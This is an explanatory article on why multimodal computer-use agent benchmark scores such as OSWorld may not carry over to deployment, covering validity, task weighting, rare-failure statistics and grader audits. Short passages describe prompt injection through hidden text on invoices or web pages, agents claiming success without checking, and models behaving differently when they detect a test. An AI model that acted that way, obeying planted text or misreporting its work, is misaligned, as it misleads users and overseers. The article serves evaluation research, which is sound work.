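# Multimodal AI agents in benchmarks and in deployment: the gap, and how evaluations can reflect real users

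## What a benchmark for multimodal agents measures

A multimodal AI agent takes in images, screens, sound or sensor data as well as text, and acts on that input through software tools, a mouse and keyboard, or a machine. One common kind, the computer-use agent, operates a desktop, phone or browser, usually using screenshots. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a fixed environment and a scoring rule.

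A benchmark score measures how well an agent did on the benchmark's tasks. But the people who read it mostly want to know whether the agent will do their own work, on their own accounts, without breaking anything. Which claims about deployment does a score support, and what further evidence do the others need? The answer depends partly on construct validity (whether a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures) and partly on external validity (whether a result holds for other tasks, users and settings). Both are easier to understand once the reader knows what happens during a test.

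### How a computer-use agent works

The model in a computer-use agent receives text and images and returns text, some of which encodes actions, such as a left click at a given pixel. Separate software, called the harness, carries out those actions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a task and a screenshot, and the model returns one or more actions. The harness performs them in order and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no action in it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the same feature in Claude models, calls this the "agent loop" and adds a cap on the number of rounds so that a stuck agent cannot run up charges indefinitely.

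Suppose an employee photographs a lunch receipt, saves the picture to the desktop and types "File this as an expense." The model can't see the screen yet, so its first reply is often just a request for a screenshot. The screenshot shows a file icon near the left edge, and the model returns a double-click at the icon's coordinates. The next screenshot shows the receipt, but it is too small to read, so the model requests a zoom and receives that region at full resolution. The receipt is for 23.80 at a café on 4 March. The model opens the expense site, starts a new claim, then sends a short batch of actions in one turn (click the amount field, type 23.80, take a screenshot). The category menu is a dropdown, which Anthropic lists among the controls that can be awkward to operate with a mouse. The model selects a category, attaches the photo, clicks Submit, checks one more screenshot and tells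 the employee that the claim has been submitted.

Any turn can introduce an error that later turns build on. If the model reads the 3 as an 8, the result is a complete but incorrect claim. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. Here, it could tell the employee that all is well when the form had rejected the attachment.

The loop can also be slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed an open-source agent, Agent S2, on 37 desktop tasks. Model calls for planning the next step and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the total time. Each call included the history of all earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. In one example, a computer-use agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a typical person under 30 seconds. These timings are for 2025 models and may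 not match current speeds.

### The four parts of a benchmark

Turning the receipt into a test item requires an instruction for the task set; a starting environment, which fixes what is on the computer when the agent starts; a harness, the software that runs the loop; and a grader, the rule for deciding whether the claim was filed. The original *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on real desktop software, has all four.

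OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. 268 use a single application, such as a spreadsheet, mail client or image editor, and 101 use several. Xie and colleagues drew on sources such as forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and chose items partly by views and votes. They found too few multi-application examples online, so they wrote many of those themselves, and they took 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the feature does not exist, and the correct response is to say so. Much of the material reflects things real people asked about, but it is not a sample of what anyone does in a working week, and Xie and colleagues did not present it as one.

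The starting environment is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A configuration file downloads the documents, opens the right windows and sizes them. Many of the 302 distinct starting states are partway through a job, because people tend to want help then and not just after switching the computer on.

The harness in the 2024 experiments showed the model its three most recent observations and actions and stopped each run after 15 steps. The input options included a screenshot alone or a screenshot with the accessibility tree, a text listing of the elements on the screen with their names and positions. On the same tasks, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, succeeded 5.26% of the time with screenshots alone and 12.17% with the tree added. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, even when reports name only the model.

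The grader is a script, or rather 134 of them. When the agent stops, a script pulls something out of the machine, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's list of cookies, and compares it with what the task called for. One task asks the agent to delete Amazon's cookies, and the script looks to see whether they are gone. Each task $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1, almost always at one end or the other, and the benchmark score is the average over all $N$ tasks:

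$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The agent's actions between the first and last screenshots affect this number only through $r_i$. For the receipt, a script might check the expense database for a claim of 23.80 with a photo attached. It would give full marks even to an agent that opened a colleague's salary folder while filing the claim.

Two later projects re-scored OSWorld runs to recover some of what the average leaves out. Abhyankar and colleagues recorded a human route through every task and found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. In later slides, Abhyankar and colleagues fold this into a weighted efficiency score:

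$$\text{WES} = \text{average}\!\left(r_i \cdot \frac{\text{human steps}_i}{\text{agent steps}_i}\right)\times\left(1-\frac{\text{average steps in failed runs}}{\text{maximum steps}}\right)$$

This measure gives half credit for a success that takes twice as many steps as a human needs, and it penalizes an agent more for failing at the step limit than for giving up early. Agent S2's score drops from 41.4% to 15.6% as a result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 met 75.7% of the subgoals and scored 83.4% on OSWorld, but the two figures come from different graders, so the gap of almost eight points is hard to interpret. The subgoals still show where a run went wrong, which a single pass or fail at the end cannot.

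Any of the four parts can also be faulty. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) treats a score as the output of a pipeline in which errors can occur at every stage, from the task to the recording of the run, the grader, and the final report.

### Twelve per cent to eighty-three

Xie and colleagues reported a best score of 12.24% in 2024. GPT-4 achieved it by reading the accessibility tree as text, so the top result on this multimodal benchmark used no visual input. The best result from screenshots alone was 5.80%. By mid-2025, when the first OSWorld-Human paper appeared, the leading agent had reached 42.5%.

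In July 2025 the maintainers repaired the benchmark and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. On the project's official site, *OSWorld*, XLANG Lab asks researchers to compare new results with the re-run ones, so scores from before and after the repair are not directly comparable. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, and Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an Italian trade press article, announced that a machine had overtaken people. In June, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* listed 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Dong's September figure for the newer Claude Opus 5 is also 83.4%.

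Xie and colleagues got the human figure of 72.36% by giving the tasks to computer science students who had basic software skills but had not used these applications before. Half the tasks took them under two minutes. Digitalic wrongly describes the figure as the mark of an expert operator. Someone who works in a spreadsheet all day would presumably do better. The figure also dates from 2024, before the repair. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points amounts to about ten tasks out of 369.

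The models improved enormously between the 12% and 83% scores, but agents also got more steps (Agent S2 had up to 50, against 15 in the original experiments), and the maintainers fixed broken tasks. Digitalic also reports findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that many of the tasks need fewer than ten steps, roughly 15% need only a text terminal, and another 30% allow shortcuts through a Python script. A fair part of the score may therefore reflect skill at writing commands, which is useful but not quite what most people mean by using a computer. Now that the top scores are close together, attention is moving to harder successors such as OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

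### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, partly because they are quick to run. XLANG Lab says that a full evaluation on rented cloud machines now takes under an hour, because many virtual machines can run at the same time. A trial with several hundred employees filing several hundred expenses would take weeks, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

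Virtual machines also make tests repeatable. Each returns to its saved state after every run, so a second team can test another agent on exactly the same half-finished spreadsheet. This made the comparison of screenshots with accessibility trees possible, and it isolated the effect more cleanly than watching people at work would have. The machines are also isolated and disposable, so an agent that wipes the disk doesn't harm anyone else.

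The plain success rate may be better for ranking agents than its critics expect. Abhyankar and colleagues report that their efficiency score deducts many points but keeps the agents in the same relative order. XLANG Lab runs some agents itself under uniform settings, lists those results separately from developers' self-reported ones, and publishes the trajectories (the full records of what each agent saw and did) for others to inspect.

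A benchmark also gives a field a shared target. OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI were among the institutions that gave feedback or helped with fixes for the 2025 repair. It is a little awkward that these companies had a hand in repairing a benchmark that tests their own models, but they had read many failed runs and knew where the faults were.

### What deployment adds

Much of what makes OSWorld repeatable is missing in deployment, when the employee asks an agent to file her receipt. In the benchmark, the agent gets one complete instruction, which two reviewers have checked for ambiguity, and no further messages. The employee's request, "File this as an expense," leaves out the project code, and when the form is half complete she remembers that a colleague owes her for one of the coffees. OpenAI's guide recommends that some harnesses let the model ask the user questions. OSWorld's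 special actions are WAIT, FAIL and DONE, so an agent can't earn credit for asking, even when that would be sensible.

A real agent works while logged in to someone's account, in systems that belong partly to other people, such as an employer's ledger, a shared folder or a client's inbox. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent stop for confirmation immediately before it deletes data, completes a payment, sends a message on the user's behalf or takes an action in medical care, and to make the user carry out the last step of a password change. OpenAI wants a person involved in anything hard to reverse. In OSWorld, restoring a snapshot reverses everything, so there is little reason for the benchmark to reward an agent for stopping to confirm at the right moment.

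Websites change as well. Eight OSWorld tasks depend on Google Drive, and they break often enough that XLANG Lab lets teams skip them and report results on the other 361. This is reasonable for people who need stable measurements, but it removes tasks disrupted by an outside service, which an agent in deployment can't skip.

In the tasks that Xie and colleagues describe, nobody is trying to hijack the agent, but in deployment someone may be. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text or images where an agent will read them, to make it follow someone other than its user. A line of white text on a supplier's invoice could do this. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds in web pages or pictures even when they conflict with the user's, and that working inside logged-in applications makes this more dangerous. The company has trained its models to resist such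 attacks and scans screenshots for them, but it still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

### Open-world and safety-critical settings

These additions concern two properties of a setting that are easy to confuse. A setting is open-world when nobody has fixed its conditions in advance, so the agent may encounter any user, any phrasing, and any website in whatever state it is in that day. A setting is safety-critical when a failure can injure people or cause grave loss. Filing expenses on the live web is open-world but mostly harmless. A robot arm that repeats one movement inside a fenced cell works in a nearly closed world but can still crush a hand. Driving in city traffic is both open-world and safety-critical. An office agent can also move from harmless to safety-critical work within an afternoon, for example if it files a lunch receipt and then reorders a patient's prescription.

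Open-world and safety-critical claims call for different evidence. An open-world claim mainly needs tests across many users, sites and ways of asking, and an average success rate over a good sample of those would be informative. A safety-critical claim depends on how often the worst failures happen and how bad they are, and hardly at all on the average. Small tests usually miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 runs, the chance that 369 independent runs would reveal even one such failure is about 3.6%. If all 369 runs passed without a disaster, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.8%, or one run in 125. Even that assumes the test runs resemble those in actual use.

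## Why a score may not carry over to deployment

A company that buys an agent because it scored 83.4% on OSWorld is making several assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The company assumes that the agent would score about the same on fresh tasks collected in the same way, that it would do about as well on other tests of computer use, and that such tests capture what people mean by using a computer. It also assumes that 83.4% is good enough for its own purposes, which depends on how valuable a success is and how harmful a failure is. Freiesleben and Zezulka write mainly about models that classify images or predict outcomes, but the same assumptions apply to agents, and if any of them is false, the score does not justify the purchase.

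### Construct validity

How well a test score reflects an ability depends on the test's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a matter of degree. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model handles large numbers. OSWorld has a similar weakness if its scores are used to claim that an agent can operate a graphical interface, because Epoch AI found that an agent can complete many of the tasks with a Python script.

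Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. While 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested. The review left out benchmarks that need audio or video and ended before many current agent benchmarks appeared, so it is better evidence about benchmarking practice in general than about computer-use tests.

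Researchers can also check construct validity with data. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of unrelated abilities should agree less. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement more strongly than a shared concept (regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138).

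One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues tested no agents, and they acknowledge that one general ability may drive many of the correlations. Still, a computer-use score can mix abilities in a similar way. An agent may fail the receipt task because it can't read the photo or because it can't work the dropdown, and the grader records a zero in either case.

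### External validity and the target population

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats external validity as a separate requirement, because evidence that a test measures the right thing does not show that its results hold in other contexts. For example, a good test of filing expenses on one company's form may predict little about an agent's performance on another company's form.

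Anyone who generalizes from a score needs to specify the target population, which is the set of users, tasks and conditions that the claim covers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI evaluators should borrow from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. They say evaluators should define the concept before building the test, then specify a population and a plan for sampling from it. Their example is measuring how often a language model produces text that demeans social groups. Outputs from typical use would show how often ordinary users run into such text, while outputs from adversarial use would help a developer build defences, so the rate from one sample can't be used in place of the rate from the other.

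For the receipt agent, the population might be every expense claim that one firm's employees file in a year, from their own laptops and accounts. A random sample of last year's claims would be a reasonable start. Few benchmark makers sample this way. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get. Many organisations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff of their own. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), they rely on ready-made tests instead, and so base decisions on scores that look rigorous but may poorly predict performance in their own deployment.

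### Deployed success as a weighted sum

With a target population in hand, deployed success is easy to write down. Let $w_k$ be the share of use that falls into task type $k$, and let $p_k$ be the agent's success rate on that type under the conditions of use:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a small example of an agent that faces two tasks. The first comes up 75% of the time, and the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts. The second comes up 25% of the time, and the agent succeeds in 80% of attempts. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, but a benchmark that counted the two tasks equally would give a score of 50%.

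The mix of clear and ambiguous requests can also affect which of two agents is better. Suppose agent A completes 90% of clear requests ("Claim 23.80 for lunch on 4 March, project 118") and 40% of ambiguous ones ("File this as an expense"). Agent B, which perhaps stops to ask more questions, completes 75% of the clear requests and 60% of the ambiguous ones.

| Share of requests that are clear | Agent A | Agent B |
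|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 70.5% |
| about 57% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 30% | 55% | 64.5% |

A is better for an office where 70% of requests are clear, while B is better by almost ten points where only 30% are. The two perform equally when four in seven requests are clear. Reviewers checked OSWorld's instructions for ambiguity, so a benchmark built that way belongs in the top row, where A appears to be ahead by 15 points.

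Every average has weights, even if nobody chose them. OSWorld's plain mean gives 27% of the weight to tasks that use several applications, because 101 of its 369 tasks do. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, groups related tasks into families. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares three ways of weighting the tasks. Equal weight per task describes a task picked at random, equal weight per family describes a family picked at random, and METR's own scheme lies between the two. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that, where possible, evaluators publish a deployment-weighted score for a few standard settings alongside the usual mean.

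### What reweighting cannot repair

If a developer published results by task type, a company could weight each result by that type's share of its own tasks and get a better estimate than the overall score. This only works for task types in the benchmark, a limit that *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) states for its own reweighting method. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks of the tested types, and those types make up 70% of its use. It might complete none or all of the other 30%, so its success rate in deployment could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

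Having only a few examples of a task type is nearly as bad. If a benchmark has ten ambiguous tasks and the agent completes four, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. If a company gives those ten tasks 70% of the weight, its overall score depends mostly on a very imprecise estimate.

Agent benchmarks leave wide gaps in the work they cover. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations, with human checks on a sample. The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for only 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its work is digital, and legal work, which is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%. OSWorld alone covered 30.4% of the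 work domains. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark makers favouring convenient tasks, which have simple instructions and results that a script can verify.

However, employment shares aren't the right weights for an agent, because people may give it far more spreadsheets than hiring decisions. A benchmark that matched the labour market perfectly could still misrepresent what users ask an agent to do.

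Success rates can also change between the test and the workplace. In the office with 70% clear requests, suppose the live expense site shows a pop-up that cuts A's success on clear requests from 90% to 80% and does not affect B. A's overall success rate falls to 68% and A loses its lead, even though the mix of requests is the same. Reweighting the old results would not have predicted this, because it would still have used the 90% rate for A on clear requests.

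Replaying old conversations doesn't solve the problem either because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, what users type depends on what the system has just told them. If the firm's previous agent never asked for a project code, its logs don't contain the answer that B would need. Evaluators often use simulated users instead, but Wallach and colleagues say these need careful validation before anyone treats them as typical. The shares may also shift, since employees who discover that B copes with vague requests will probably send it vaguer ones.

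### Errors in both directions

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can make agents look either better or worse than they are.

Their case for overestimation starts with the precision that a benchmark requires. A task needs an exact instruction and, usually, an automatic grader. A developer can use both for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from what earns a reward. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. In a longer essay on the same work, Kapoor and colleagues say that developers could therefore train models directly on data from prominent benchmarks. Even if the developer holds back the test tasks, the training tasks may closely resemble them. An agent could become excellent at filling in the mock company's expense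 form but improve very little on other companies' forms.

Contamination can cause the same error more directly. It happens when test tasks, or close paraphrases of them, enter a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer it ought to work out. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which increases the chance that the material was already in a model's training data. Agents face an extra risk because a leaked item may include the steps of a solution. For example, XLANG Lab publishes OSWorld trajectories, and any successful run among them shows how to complete the task. Kapoor and colleagues say that leakage is common among prominent benchmarks, though they don't measure how much it raises scores.

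An older case suggests that this kind of familiarity does not explain every gap. For years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. If years of tuning had caused the drop, it should have been larger for newer models, but it was smaller for newer and more accurate ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images. Unlike current models, those classifiers were not trained on huge scrapes of the web, so the case is better evidence about tuning to a test than about leaked answers.

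Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do. An agent that could do a task may fail because it hits a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), exceeds a site's rate limit or gets stuck on an unreliable button. Benchmark makers can't have someone standing by to clear these obstacles across hundreds of tasks. Small budgets have a similar effect. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler, and Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on having an agent publish an iPhone app. At $1,000 a task, a benchmark the size of OSWorld would cost $369,000 per agent, so benchmark makers keep tasks short and cap the number of steps.

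Much of this argument about underestimation concerns the best an agent can do. Kapoor and colleagues want early warning of abilities that may soon become common, so they are willing to spend freely and let a person help. An employer wants to know how the agent will do in everyday work on the employer's budget. A CAPTCHA that stops the agent obscures the result Kapoor and colleagues are looking for, but it is a real failure for the employer if the live site has the same CAPTCHA and nobody is there to solve it. A single score can therefore underestimate the agent's best performance and overestimate its performance in normal use.

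### When a biased score still ranks agents correctly

A buyer can choose correctly between agents A and B even if their scores are wrong, as long as the scores put them in the right order. The order is guaranteed to be right if one agent does better on every type of task, because it then comes out ahead however the task types are weighted. The order is also right if every agent's score drops by the same number of points in deployment.

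When each agent has its own strengths, the outcome depends on the size of the lead. If success rates by task type stay fixed, the gap in use is the gap on the test plus a correction for the change in mix:

$$\Delta_{\text{use}} = \Delta_{\text{test}} + \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{use}} - w_k^{\text{test}}\right)\left(p_k^{A} - p_k^{B}\right)$$

Suppose agent A beats agent B by 15 points on clear requests and loses by 20 on ambiguous ones. If 70% of requests are clear on the test but only 30% are in deployment, A leads by 4.5 points on the test and trails by 9.5 in deployment. The gap moves by 14 points because the share of clear requests falls by 40 percentage points and A's margin differs by 35 points between the two types (0.4 × 35 = 14). If A had led by 20 points on the test, with the same 35-point difference, it would still be ahead in deployment.

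ImageNet is the best-known case of a ranking that held on new test data. Models scored lower on the new images but stayed in largely the same order, and on one version of the new test set none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite another study in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but that claims about absolute error rates need much more caution.

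The same may not hold for agents. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) cites a finding that rankings are stable only when all models are trained on the same data. Competitors in the ImageNet challenge shared a training set. Companies that build agents train on different data, so contamination may raise one agent's score but not another's.

Evidence on whether agent rankings hold is mixed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can reproduce the ranking from the full set. It uses a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. One data-driven method of choosing tasks averaged 0.99 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In its worst case on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, it fell to 0.56 because the selection had overfitted to the agents used to make it. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty kept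 the correlation above 0.87 wherever that method was well defined. These comparisons all stay within a benchmark, and moving to real users is a bigger change. Blind comparisons with users can test whether the ranking still holds.

A lead also has to be larger than chance would produce. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a benchmark score $\bar p$ over $M$ tasks, each attempted $N$ times, into two parts:

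$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of that rate across tasks. Repeating the tasks reduces only the term divided by $N$. With 100 random draws from their two-task example, one attempt each gives a standard error of 4.8 points. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 2.6 points, because the random draw of tasks also contributes error. All of this assumes that tasks are selected at random from the target population. As Milletarì and Kundu put it, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix."

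On a benchmark with 369 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about two points if each task is attempted once. The difference between Gemini 3.5 Flash (78.4%) and GPT-5.5 (78.7%) amounts to a single task, so anyone choosing between them for office work can ignore it.

### Rare failures

A correct ranking doesn't show whether even the best agent is safe enough for safety-critical work. A clean record on 369 runs rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.8%, and the same calculation works for any number of runs. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

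$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/$n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one run fails, the bound becomes roughly 4.7/$n$, and the same claim requires about 47,000 runs. The very large mileages cited in arguments about self-driving cars come from the same arithmetic.

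Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, should change someone's mind. Her example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for language models. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and one harmful output would be stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur works in a security firm's research lab and her paper is a preprint, but anyone can check this part with simple algebra.

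A computer-use agent can get through all 369 OSWorld tasks in under an hour, so thirty thousand runs, or about 82 passes, would take less than four days. But those runs would not be independent evidence about real use. Suppose that one task in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit, always ends in disaster, perhaps because an invoice is in a currency that the payment form converts without warning. Even a random sample of 369 tasks has a 69% chance of containing no such task, and repeating the sample 82 times would then miss the problem every time.

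The 30,000 runs therefore have to come from the conditions of use, with fresh requests, documents and websites. Collecting them is far more expensive than restarting a virtual machine, and they still leave out attackers. An attacker who finds the one invoice in 10,000 that breaks the agent can send copies to every customer, so its rarity in ordinary use offers no protection. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Kaur notes that if a model uses one strategy for the whole evaluation, the runs are no longer independent evidence, and adding more does little to show how the model behaves when it detects no test.

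## Audits of benchmarks, graders and agent software

The calculations so far have treated every recorded success and failure as correct. Auditors have checked this by regrading saved runs, and they found mistakes in both directions. Scores are too low when a grader rejects good work, and too high when it accepts bad work or the agent can look up a task's answer. In other audits, the model stays the same while the software around it is changed, which can move a score by more than 30 points.

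### False failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, by Zihan Dong, Rui Qian and six co-authors, divides evaluation into four stages. In task construction, a website may have changed since someone wrote the task, or the answer may be online where an agent with a browser can find it. In trajectory observation, the log may omit the screenshot needed to establish what happened. In scoring, a script may reject a correct answer because it came in an unexpected form. In reporting, a success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent, the task or the grader caused a failure.

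To find out how often this happens, Dong and colleagues took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified, and the rest came in nearly equal numbers from WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use mock websites; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which has questions that require research on the open web. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, read every run with its screenshots and labelled it. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Only the models labelled the other 46.

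Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%) the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in 7 (4.7%) the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
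| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

One WebArena agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, but the grader marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. An AssistantBench agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

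The overall error rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), and the rates for single benchmarks are much more so. WorkArena had no grader errors in 24 runs, which rules out only error rates above about 12%. On the 104 runs that all four raters reviewed, which were deliberately the hard ones, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model flagged 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the other flagged 6 instead of 10. Auditing a computer-use benchmark from text logs alone would probably miss many of the grader's mistakes.

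### Why the other runs failed

Dong and colleagues classified each of the 122 genuine failures by the earliest mistake that made the run fail, using categories adapted from a scheme for teams of agents. In the largest group, 39.3% of the failures, the agent failed to check or to notice feedback. In 36 of these runs it repeated an action that changed nothing, in 8 it stopped too early, and in 4 it skipped a check or did it incorrectly. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

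Planning failures made up another 35.2%. The agent got stuck repeating itself without finding another approach (20 runs), broke the task's instructions (18) or relied on a feature that didn't exist (5). Poor execution, such as clicking the wrong control, caused only 13.9% of failures. The remaining 14 runs fitted none of these groups or could have fitted more than one.

If this pattern holds in an office, an agent filing the lunch receipt is more likely to keep pressing Submit after the form has rejected the photo than to miss the button. The proportions are rough. The two models agreed only moderately on causes (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and 93 of the 150 runs come from a 2025 collection, so newer agents may fail differently.

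### False successes

Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, the audit can't show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low or too high overall. Let $s$ be the recorded success rate, $f$ the share of failures in which the agent had in fact succeeded, $b$ the share of failures on broken tasks, and $g$ the share of successes that should have been failures. If the evaluator drops broken tasks from the count, the corrected score is

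$$s^{*} = \frac{s(1-g) + (1-s)f}{1-(1-s)b}$$

With the audit's figures for $f$ and $b$ and no false successes, a recorded score of 40% becomes 47.7% and a recorded 80% becomes 82.9%. But if more than about 3.6% of the successes recorded for an agent at 80% are false, its true score is below 80%. For an agent at 40%, the corresponding threshold is about 19%. False successes therefore matter most for the leading agents, because most of their recorded results are successes. The share of these agents' recorded failures that are wrong may also be higher than the audit found, because they make fewer mistakes of their own but face the same broken tasks.

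Some audits do look at successes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and co-authors offer a checklist for building agent benchmarks, based on their own experience, a survey of good practice and previously reported problems. They found that SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can repair real software, runs too few tests to catch every faulty repair, and that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. Such flaws can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 20% could be reported as 40%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate by 33%. All three benchmarks are text-only, so these figures can't be used as the value of $g$ for OSWorld.

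OSWorld has a similar weakness. An agent that declared every task impossible would pass the 30 impossible ones and score 8.1%, more than the best screenshot-only result in the original OSWorld experiments (5.80%).

Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check of multimodal agents' successes in *MacAgentBench*, a set of 676 tasks in 25 applications on macOS. They ran one strong agent on the whole benchmark, read its log for every task, and found no false successes or false failures. This is reassuring, but they were checking their own graders and used only one agent. A different agent might reach a correct result by a route that the grading scripts don't recognise, as happened in OSWorld.

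### What the logs contain

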